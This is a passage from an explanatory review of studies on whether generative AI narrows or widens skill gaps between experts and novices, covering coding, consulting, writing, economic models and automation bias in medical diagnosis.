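These studies mostly cover tools from 2023 and 2024. A more recent study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code writes, runs and repairs software for a person who describes what they want, and falls somewhere between advice and automation. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

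Claude read the transcript of each session and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Because the rating is specific to the task, an experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

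Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", requires Claude to judge that the person achieved what they set out to do and the transcript to contain firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic separately looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Sessions rated novice | Sessions rated higher |
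|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions: verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions: failed, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

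These figures compare sessions from the same month that involved the same subject, the same kind of work, similar estimated value and users in the same broad type of occupation. In troubled sessions, novices were about three times as likely as other users to end with nothing, which is consistent with the claim that expertise helps people recover from errors. Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, so most of the advantage came with a working knowledge of the subject.

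Having a job in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software workers, though Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied.

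Claude Code seems to have made up for much of non-programmers' lack of coding skill, but not for a poor understanding of the problem. A lawyer can now get a working program that finds missing clauses in contracts, provided the lawyer knows which clauses ought to be there. This supports the levelling view for coding skill. However, the lawyers and managers in the data had already chosen to use a coding tool, so they may not be typical of their professions.

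Anthropic sells Claude Code and chose what to publish about it, but the study's measurements are a more basic problem. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the two ratings overlap. Asking Claude to run tests counts as a sign of expertise and passing them counts as evidence of success, so a user who requests tests scores higher on both even if the program is no better. Claude is also likely to correct the user more often when a session is going badly, which lowers the expertise rating. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove this overlap. Anthropic reports that its ratings agree with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but a stronger model reading the same transcript could make the same mistake. The study also has no record of whether anyone went on to use the code.

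The study also has no sessions without AI, so it shows a gap between novices and experts who use Claude Code but not whether the tool widened it. Novices who succeed 15% of the time with Claude Code might almost never succeed without it, in which case the tool may have narrowed the gap even though experts succeed twice as often. To find out, Anthropic would need to measure how both groups do on the same tasks without AI, as Cruces and colleagues did in Argentina.

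Whether the gap grows or shrinks may eventually be more informative than its size. Anthropic writes that a shrinking advantage of expertise would suggest that models are starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. Over the seven months, success rates rose in both groups, but the five-point gap between occupations did not change.

### Skill with the AI itself

Anand and Idan's trial supports a different version of the expertise view, in which the important skill is using AI rather than knowing the subject. The participants were 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates. They studied how LLMs work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group used only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other used anything except an LLM, such as textbooks and videos. The ChatGPT group then averaged 56% on a multiple-choice exam, against 48% for the others.

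Grades and prior knowledge did not predict which students gained, but a skill that Anand and Idan call AI Interaction Competence did. It includes prompting well, checking the answers and refining them over several rounds. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the others if they had this skill, and much less if they lacked it.

Anand and Idan contradict themselves on how they measured this skill. They list it among the things that students rated for themselves in the survey beforehand, but in the results they say that they inferred it from behaviour and did not ask students to assess it. They describe no test that could have produced a measure based on behaviour.

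A self-rating may partly reflect confidence, or how much someone already uses ChatGPT. A behavioural measure would be more convincing, but only if the researchers took it before the students began studying. A later measure could reflect how well the study sessions went.

The choice of subject adds to the problem, because the exam was about how LLMs work, and someone who is good at using them probably knows something about that. The skill measure correlated moderately with scores on the first test (0.46), so it may partly measure subject knowledge. Twenty people also dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, so the remaining groups are no longer quite the ones formed by random assignment. The study found no link between prior knowledge and gains, but with 179 students this is weak evidence that none exists.

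The Kenyan trial offers a rough check on this version of the view. Otis and colleagues compared owners who had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial with those who had not, and found no sign that the adviser helped one group more than the other. Frequent use does not necessarily mean skill, and the researchers report conflicting figures for it. They put weekly users at 36% in the appendix to the published paper, but write in their article for managers that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool. Still, if general fluency with chatbots were the main factor, the two groups would probably have differed in how much they benefited.

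If subject knowledge is what counts, novices can't expect much from open-ended advice until they have learned the subject, which may take years. Skill with AI, if that is what counts instead, might be quicker to teach. Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training, but their experiment did not test it. They instead gave the students who knew least a one-off list of the essential topics in a sensible order. Students who used ChatGPT with this list averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for those who used ChatGPT without it. The list seemed to help students with weak AI skills most, and it also brought scores closer together, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

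The gain from the list could be due to chance, since it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But it fits the results from the Kenyan trial and the support centres. The students with the list did not have to work out what to ask about, because someone who knew the subject had already done so.

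## The view that the direction depends on the task and the AI

Defenders of the conditional view accept both sets of results. They argue that the support agents had a narrow job and an assistant suited to it, while the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what to ask and which advice to take, so neither result would carry over to the other setting.

This view can fit any result after the fact, so it is useful only if it predicts which conditions narrow the gap and which widen it. Economists have proposed several theories that make such predictions, and two company experiments have compared conditions directly.

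### A task that suited GPT-4 and one that did not

The larger experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that accepts about 1% of applicants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 of its consultants, all early in their careers there. They call the uneven boundary of what an AI can do the "jagged frontier". When two tasks look equally hard to a consultant, the AI may be able to do only one of them.

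Every consultant first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work and to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

One group of 385 consultants did work that suited GPT-4. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and take it to launch in 18 steps, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster than those without it.

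The weaker half gained 43% and the stronger half 17%, the figures Lichtinger cites, but these probably overstate the difference. The chart in the journal article compares consultants who had GPT-4 with their own scores on the earlier task, so regression to the mean could account for part of the difference. The earlier task was also a poor guide to the later one, since a consultant who had scored a full point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task. Scores were, if anything, more spread out among consultants with GPT-4 (an SD of 0.61, or 0.52 with the introduction) than among those without AI (0.45).

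The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. They had sales figures in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and GPT-4 tended to miss this unless the user guided it. BCG uses similar cases in job interviews, so its consultants are good at them.

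| | Chose the right brand | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts | 60% | 26 minutes |

Across the two groups with GPT-4, the share of right answers was 19 percentage points lower than without it. The consultants were free to ignore its advice, and they knew this kind of problem well. The introduction to prompts, which had helped a little on the shoe task, seems to have made things worse here, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. Perhaps people who have just learned to use a tool are more inclined to trust it.

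GPT-4 also made wrong answers more persuasive. Graders who did not know which brand was right scored each recommendation for coherence. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10 by the researchers' estimates, compared with about 6 for right ones written without it. Only about 20 consultants chose the wrong brand without AI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a client or manager would struggle to catch these mistakes by reading the report.

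The experiment is good evidence that the same AI can help people with one part of their job and harm them in another, but it is weaker evidence about gaps because Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not break down the brand results by skill. The harm may have fallen mostly on weaker consultants, as one would expect on the expertise view, or on stronger ones, who had more to lose. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to be right, but that figure combines people with and without GPT-4.

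The brand task was also a single problem, which the researchers designed to be too hard for a 2023 model. It is a poor guide to what current models can't do, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new release can bring any given task within AI's abilities. Their more durable finding is that skilled people could not tell whether a task was within those abilities.

### Writers, marketers and programmers

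The BCG trial compared people in the same occupation. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do the work of a different occupation. In 2024 they ran an experiment with 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading firm. Twelve were analysts who regularly wrote articles for the firm's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists who knew what the writers did but did not write articles. The remaining 40 were software developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or writing.

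Each person planned an article, with an outline and key points, and then wrote it. Chance decided who could use an AI tool that the company had built for this work. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores:

| | Planning, without AI | Planning, with AI | Writing, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
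| Marketers | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

At the planning stage, the tool closed a gap of about 0.8 points. At the writing stage, it brought the marketers level with the writers but did not help the technologists, who scored about 3.4 with or without it. Rand (2026) reports in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* that planning took 23 minutes with the tool and 63 without it, and writing took 22 minutes with it and 87 without.

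Vendraminelli and colleagues call this limit the "GenAI wall". From interviews with the participants, they concluded that a plan only has to be sensible, which most educated people can judge, while a good article depends on choices of wording, which most cannot judge. Many technologists pasted in the tool's text because they did not know what to change. The marketers knew what to change, and Olga Pirog, who ran data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that they "knew what good content looked like".

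This is the clearest support for the conditional view, because the same people used the same tool on two parts of one job and the gap closed on only one. But the groups were very small. Only 12 writers took part, some of them without AI, so scores of 3.96 and 3.92 cannot establish that marketers write as well as writers. The explanation also came from interviews conducted afterward.

The result for planning has some independent support. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) describes a larger experiment on product development with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, in which AI narrowed the difference between the ideas of technical and commercial staff.

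### How a better AI can widen a gap it once narrowed

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows why gaps between experts and novices need not close as AI improves. A tool that wrote excellent articles by itself could have closed the gap at IG, because the technologists could have pasted in its text and matched everyone else.

In one theory, a job consists of several tasks that complement one another, and a worker's output depends on skill at each. Workers hand a task to an AI only if it is better at the task than they are. The effect on the gap between experts and novices depends on how the AI's skill compares with each worker's, and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

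Here is an invented example. A job consists of research and writing, and output is skill at research multiplied by skill at writing. The AI can do only the research. (Benzell and Myers also take the square root, which changes the size of the gaps but not whether they rise or fall from one column to the next.)

| Worker (research skill, writing skill) | Output without AI | With AI of research skill 6 | With AI of research skill 12 |
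|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker all-rounder (2, 2) | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Stronger all-rounder (6, 4) | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| *Difference* | *20* | *12* | *24* |
| Research specialist (6, 2) | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Writing specialist (2, 7) | 14 | 42 | 84 |
| *Difference* | *2* | *30* | *60* |

Among the all-rounders, the first AI triples the weaker worker's output but adds nothing to the stronger worker's, because the stronger worker can already research as well as the AI. The second AI is better at research than either of them, so both leave the research to it and differ only in writing. From then on, every improvement in the AI adds twice as much to the better writer's output. The difference between their outputs falls from 20 to 12 with the first AI, then rises to 24 with the second. The ratio falls from 6 to 2 and stays there. The second AI therefore doubles the gap if a researcher measures it as a difference,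 but doesn't change it if they measure it as a ratio.

The two specialists start out almost level, with the writing specialist ahead by 2. If the AI does the research, it helps the research specialist little but removes the writing specialist's only weakness, so the gap widens from the start. If the AI did the writing instead, the research specialist would gain and soon overtake the writing specialist. At some point the difference would again be 2, but with the research specialist ahead. A study that compared only the size of the gap before and after would not show that they had changed places.

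So it matters whether real workers are more like the all-rounders or the specialists. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a college entrance test. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 across industries and occupations. Social and manual skills, however, tend to be negatively correlated in the studies they review.

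The pattern may differ within a single firm. If a firm hires people who are about equally productive, anyone it hires who is weak at one task must be strong at another. The two specialists above could easily be colleagues, since they produce 12 and 14, but the two all-rounders probably could not. The same AI might therefore narrow gaps across a country and widen them within a firm. How often this happens is unclear, because firms do not sort workers so neatly.

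Benzell and Myers list ten experiments on generative AI, seven in which it narrowed gaps and three in which it widened them (investment analysis, running a small business and debating). They speculate that narrowing has been more common because the AI in most of these trials was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and because people who are good at one cognitive skill tend to be good at others. To check this, researchers would have to measure each person's skill at each task, and the AI's skill when it works alone, before giving people the AI. Testing the central prediction, that a gap can fall and then rise as the AI improves, would require a trial that gives similar people assistants of different ability. None of the trials described so far did that.

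The theory also leaves out the main problem in the expertise view, because it assumes that workers always know whether the AI is better than they are. Under that assumption, nobody can lose by having access to it. Suppose the AI in the example had a research skill of only 3. A stronger all-rounder who wrongly trusted it would fall from 24 to 12, while the weaker one would rise from 4 to 6. The gap would shrink from 20 to 6, mostly because the stronger worker did worse. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the results from BCG and Kenya don't fit their assumption.

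### The skills that AI leaves to people

In the example, writing was the skill that remained valuable. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) try to identify more generally which skills will remain valuable. They distinguish implementation, the skill of carrying something out, from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is clear, as when a doctor picks a treatment after making a diagnosis.

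They describe work as a series of improvements. At each step the worker notices a possible improvement with probability γ and gains a net benefit M from making it. The work ends when the worker fails to notice another. The expected total is:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

A designer who notices an improvement half the time (γ = 0.5) can expect a total of M, and one who notices it 80% of the time can expect 4M. Software that makes each improvement easier raises M. If M goes from 1 to 2, the first designer's total rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 4 to 8, so the gap between them doubles from 3 to 6.

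Two designers may be equally good at noticing improvements (γ = 0.8) but differ in how well they carry them out, with M = 1 for one and M = 2 for the other. Their expected totals are 4 and 8. If the software carries out the improvements for both and raises M to 3, each can expect 12 and the gap disappears. The same software can therefore widen or close a gap, depending on which skill people differ in.

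Payoff judgment usually works in the same direction as opportunity judgment. For example, a more accurate diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows how to treat the disease. The exception is when the tool leads the doctor to put in so much less effort that results suffer.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality may fall at first, as a tool makes implementation skill less valuable, and rise later, as differences in judgment matter more. They suggest that computers have reached the later stage and that AI is still in the early one. This is a plausible reading of history, but the theory was meant to explain results that were already known, so its fit with them is weak support. The Kenyan trial matches the theory more closely, since the adviser gave both groups similar ideas and the owners had to choose among them, although Otis and colleagues did not measure judgment directly.

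The prediction that the gap will later widen also depends on judgment remaining a human job. Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI already supplies some of it. An AI that identified most of the improvements itself would also narrow the gap in opportunity judgment. Similarly, in Benzell and Myers's theory, the gap disappears once AI surpasses everyone at every task, and until then it depends on the remaining tasks. Much of the disagreement over the long run is about which tasks those will be, and whether the people who are now ahead will be better at them.

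Autor and Thompson (2025), whose work Agrawal and colleagues build on, argue that technology's effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes the tasks that take expertise or the ones that don't. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *AI and jobs*. If a navigation app finds the route, a taxi driver no longer needs to know the streets, so more people can do the job and pay may fall. If software takes over an accountant's data entry, the remaining work is harder on average and may pay better. In the first case novices catch up with experts, but the expertise loses some of its value. Trials like those at BCG and IG cannot test this because they do not track pay.

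### Advising and acting alone

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that an AI that drafts replies for a support agent and one that answers customers itself would have opposite effects on who gains, even if both knew the same things.

Their theory starts from how firms organize knowledge. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. In a law firm, a junior might review a contract and take an unusual clause to a partner. This saves the partner's time, which is scarce.

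An AI that can only advise helps the junior most. The junior can ask the AI about the unusual clause without competing with it for contracts to review. The advice is also cheap, because the AI's computing power cannot earn more by doing the routine work instead. The partner gains less, since the AI competes with the partner in giving advice and cannot take over routine work.

With an AI that can also act alone, the outcome depends on how much it knows:

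- If it knows about as much as a junior, the least knowledgeable people lose. They compete with it for routine work, and the best experts turn to supporting the AI's work, which leaves juniors to get help from people who know less. The best experts gain, because they can apply their knowledge to a great deal of cheap work.
- If it knows about as much as a partner, the least and the most knowledgeable both gain. The least knowledgeable get cheap help with hard problems, and the most knowledgeable can hand routine work to very capable AI. Some people in the middle go from solving problems back to routine work.

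Total output is higher when the AI can act alone, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

No trial described so far has randomly given some workers an AI that advises and others an AI that acts alone. Ide and Talamàs instead sort existing studies into these two groups. They treat the trials with support agents, professional writers and consultants as evidence about AI that advises, and cite three other papers as evidence about AI that acts alone. MIT later said it had no confidence in one of those three, the materials-science paper, so the evidence about AI that acts alone is weaker than it first appeared.

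The Kenyan trial is a problem for the prediction that AI advice narrows gaps, because the AI there could only give advice and the weaker owners did worse with it. In the theory behind the prediction, an adviser who knows enough solves the problem, so the user never has to judge the advice. The prediction therefore seems most reliable where bad advice is rare or easy to spot. It also concerns incomes after firms have reorganized, which a trial lasting a few weeks cannot measure.

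### What reviews of the evidence find

No review to date has produced a pooled estimate of how effects differ by skill, which would help to settle some of this. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, statistically combined many studies and found an average productivity gain of 17% across users of all kinds, with large differences between studies. Imas reviewed individual studies up to March 2026 and found that less skilled or less experienced people usually gained most, with notable exceptions, but did not calculate a combined figure.

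A simple count of results would favour the levelling view, but it would partly reflect the tasks researchers choose. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how far its parts depend on one another, and how much context it requires. By this measure, more than 70% of experiments used simple tasks, on which novices tended to gain more. On complex tasks, low-skilled workers gained more in some studies and high-skilled workers in others. So complexity alone does not seem to determine whether AI narrows or widens the gap.

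In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas and a co-author (2026) argue that AI narrows gaps when researchers give people a well-defined task that the AI is good at, and widens them when users choose the task themselves. Their main evidence is the Kenyan trial. They attribute its result to low performers asking for help with harder problems, an explanation that Otis and colleagues have since dropped. The broader pattern may still hold, but the trial now points more to how users choose among the AI's answers than to which questions they ask.

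The review also cites Google's internal trial of AI coding tools, in which more experienced developers saw larger effects. Those developers did not choose their task, so the result fits better with a theory about checking AI's work than with one about choosing what to ask.

Even with more studies, a single pooled figure would be hard to interpret, because trials differ in how they sort people into experts and novices and how they measure results. If the direction does depend on conditions, the average would mostly reflect which conditions researchers happened to study. It would be more useful to record for each trial how well the AI does the task alone, how well each group does it without AI, and whether users have to supply the context themselves. Researchers could then see which of these predicts the change in the gap.

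## Whether novices can tell good AI advice from bad

People often follow advice they can't check. Few patients could explain why their doctor chose a particular antibiotic, but most are still better off taking it. On the levelling view, a novice can treat an AI adviser the same way, as long as it is usually right. Defenders of the expertise view reply that a novice who accepts all of the advice also accepts its mistakes. The weaker business owners in Kenya, for example, got much the same advice as the stronger ones but seem to have acted on the wrong parts of it.

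Both sides could be right, because how much a novice loses by not checking depends on how often the advice is wrong.

### When it is enough to follow

Suppose a novice answers 40% of questions correctly without help and an expert answers 80%, a gap of 40 percentage points. Both get advice from an AI that is correct a fraction p of the time. The novice accepts all of it and so scores p. The expert accepts 95% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is still right 80% of the time.

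When the advice is correct, the expert ends up right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. When it is wrong, the figure is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. So:

Expert's score = 0.99p + 0.72(1 − p) = 0.72 + 0.27p

Gap = 0.72 + 0.27p − p = 0.72 − 0.73p

| Share of advice that is correct | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
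| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

AI advice narrows the gap between experts and novices only if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. If it is right between 30% and 40% of the time, the expert gains a little from the advice and the novice loses.

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a novice who accepts all of its advice almost catches up with the expert. If that novice is right 40% of the time without the AI, learning to check advice as well as the expert does would raise their score just from 0.90 to 0.91. Spotting a mistake is useful only to someone who has a better answer or knows where to get one. With an AI that is right half the time, the same skill would raise the novice's score from 0.50 to about 0.67.

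The example assumes that the expert does as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. In practice, questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for the expert too, which would make the expert's checking less valuable and the gap smaller.

It also assumes that the novice and the expert get equally good advice, although a novice may describe the problem badly or leave out something important. If the AI's answers are right 90% of the time for the expert but only 45% of the time for the novice, the expert scores 0.96 and the novice 0.45. That gap of 0.51 is wider than the gap without AI, and it would narrow only if more than 56% of the AI's answers to the novice were right. Skill at eliciting good advice therefore matters even for a novice who never checks the answers.

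On some real tasks, novices seem to do well by simply following AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed the same five cases of rare blood disease. Blood specialists did better than the other doctors when they worked alone, but there were no significant differences between the levels once everyone had seen an LLM's suggested diagnoses. With seven doctors at each level, the study could easily have missed a modest remaining gap.

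### Wrong advice in radiology

Researchers who study how people handle wrong advice need to know which advice is wrong, so they often insert the errors themselves. Much of this work involves radiologists, whose years of training give a convenient measure of expertise. Accepting a machine's output too readily is usually called automation bias.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, a resident saw either an estimate that agreed with expert opinion or one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening in a year.

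In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 real mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Readers | Right decisions with correct advice | Right decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-imaging cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
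| Breast-imaging cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the mammogram study, inexperienced and very experienced readers were less than 3 points apart when the advice was correct and 26 points apart when it was wrong. Among the residents, the gap was 13 points with correct advice and 44 with wrong advice. This fits the accept-or-reject example, in which most of the experts' advantage comes from the cases the AI gets wrong.

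On a scale from 1 to 5, the early-stage residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1. Some of the early-stage residents may have sensed a problem without knowing enough to overrule the AI. The mistakes could be serious, as in the cancer cases, where the share of early-stage residents who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48%.

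The study had only ten residents in each group, and the AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The residents also never worked without the AI, so the study can't show whether juniors would have been better off without it.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with markings from commercial software and once without. Half of the scans had at least one false marking, and these were errors the software had really made.

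The three least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it, while the three most experienced went from 94% to 97%. But the least experienced also raised more false alarms with the software. They correctly cleared 66% of the patients without an aneurysm, down from 81%, while the most experienced improved from 88% to 94%. The gap in finding aneurysms disappeared, but the gap in clearing patients without one grew from 7 points to 28. With so few patients, the changes in false alarms could be due to chance.

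The false markings had a clearer effect. The least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at those spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, compared with 9 without it. The most experienced readers were certain 19 times both with and without the software.

Whether the software narrowed the gap depends on how bad each kind of error is. The radiologists in the study agreed that missing an aneurysm is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, and by that standard the novices gained a great deal. In a field where false alarms lead to surgery, the same pattern could mean that novices do more harm than before.

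Other studies also find that wrong AI advice misleads less experienced people more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among student radiographers and 4.3% among qualified ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

### People with no medical training

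In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested people who had not been to medical school. The researchers took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from a health website, then had an LLM answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the LLM's answers, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group, though this included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

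About 100 online participants then read a sample of the replies and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Without knowing who had written the replies, a second group of about 100 rated the low-accuracy AI replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they would be quite likely to follow them. Participants also found the inaccurate replies as easy to understand as the accurate ones.

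The main finding of that study was that readers had no way of noticing the LLM's mistakes. The LLM is now well out of date, and current models make fewer such mistakes, but better models don't give readers a way to notice the ones that remain.

Novices do not accept all AI advice. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 lay people to choose one of three diagnoses for short descriptions of symptoms. The participants then heard a recommendation from what they took to be an AI and chose again. They changed their answer 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted their first choice and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the study doesn't show whether people followed the better recommendations.

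If novices reject advice more or less at random, they lose most of what the AI could give them. Suppose the novice in the example switches 46% of the time when the AI disagrees, whether or not it is right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the novice scores about 0.63, instead of the 0.90 they would get by always following it. The gap is then 0.33, not much narrower than the 0.40 without AI. Trials in which members of the public asked chatbots about symptoms also found that people discarded correct diagnoses.

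Warnings therefore have both benefits and drawbacks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 people on the use of LLMs for health information. Among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those who scored lowest on a short test of AI knowledge trusted LLMs the most. Other participants read cards that explained the risks in more detail, which lowered trust by about 0.45 SD on average, and by more among people who knew little about AI.

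The cards made people more confident about when to rely on an LLM only if they already understood AI fairly well. Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes, so some participants may have made better decisions afterwards without feeling more confident. A warning that makes novices doubt all AI advice equally would hurt them if the advice is usually right.

### Experts make mistakes too

The example also overstates how well experts reject bad advice. In the mammogram study, even the very experienced readers were right only 45.5% of the time when given wrong advice, so they must have accepted far more than 10% of it.

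Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

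Doctors who had the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on the cases that contained them, close to the 32 points that early-stage residents lost in the breast-imaging study. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

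Experts sometimes follow advice they don't believe. Two of the radiologists Kim and colleagues studied said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

If the AI is right half the time, an expert who accepts half of its wrong advice, instead of a tenth, scores 0.70, which is worse than the 0.80 they would get alone. The gap narrows to 0.20, but about half of the narrowing comes from the expert's decline. At Alibaba, a decline among top agents also explained part of the narrowing, though a smaller part.

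Experts also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial of 50 American doctors that compared those who could use an LLM with those who had only the usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so a novice who copied its answers would probably have beaten most of the doctors.

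That trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that later work points to larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the LLM is part of a collaborative workflow. More experienced doctors can gain a lot in the right circumstances. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency specialists using AI to detect collapsed lungs improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

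### Knowing how good your own judgment is

A doctor who ignores good advice and a resident who accepts bad advice would both do better if they knew how likely they were to be right on their own. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, call this calibration. A well-calibrated person who says they are 75% sure is right about 75% of the time. Two people who are equally bad at a task can differ in calibration if only one of them knows how bad they are.

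Researchers showed 732 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. This group knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The researchers used the photographs without AI estimates to measure each participant's ability (the share they got right) and calibration (how close their average confidence was to that share).

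The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Their estimates imply the following gains, in percentage points, for people one SD above or below average on each trait:

| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| High ability | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The people who gained most from the AI's advice were bad at the task and knew it. Less confident participants did relatively badly on photographs the AI got wrong, because they deferred to it too much, and more confident ones did relatively badly on those it got right.

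Overconfidence was much more common, with almost four-fifths of the participants overrating themselves. Among those with the AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying its answer every time.

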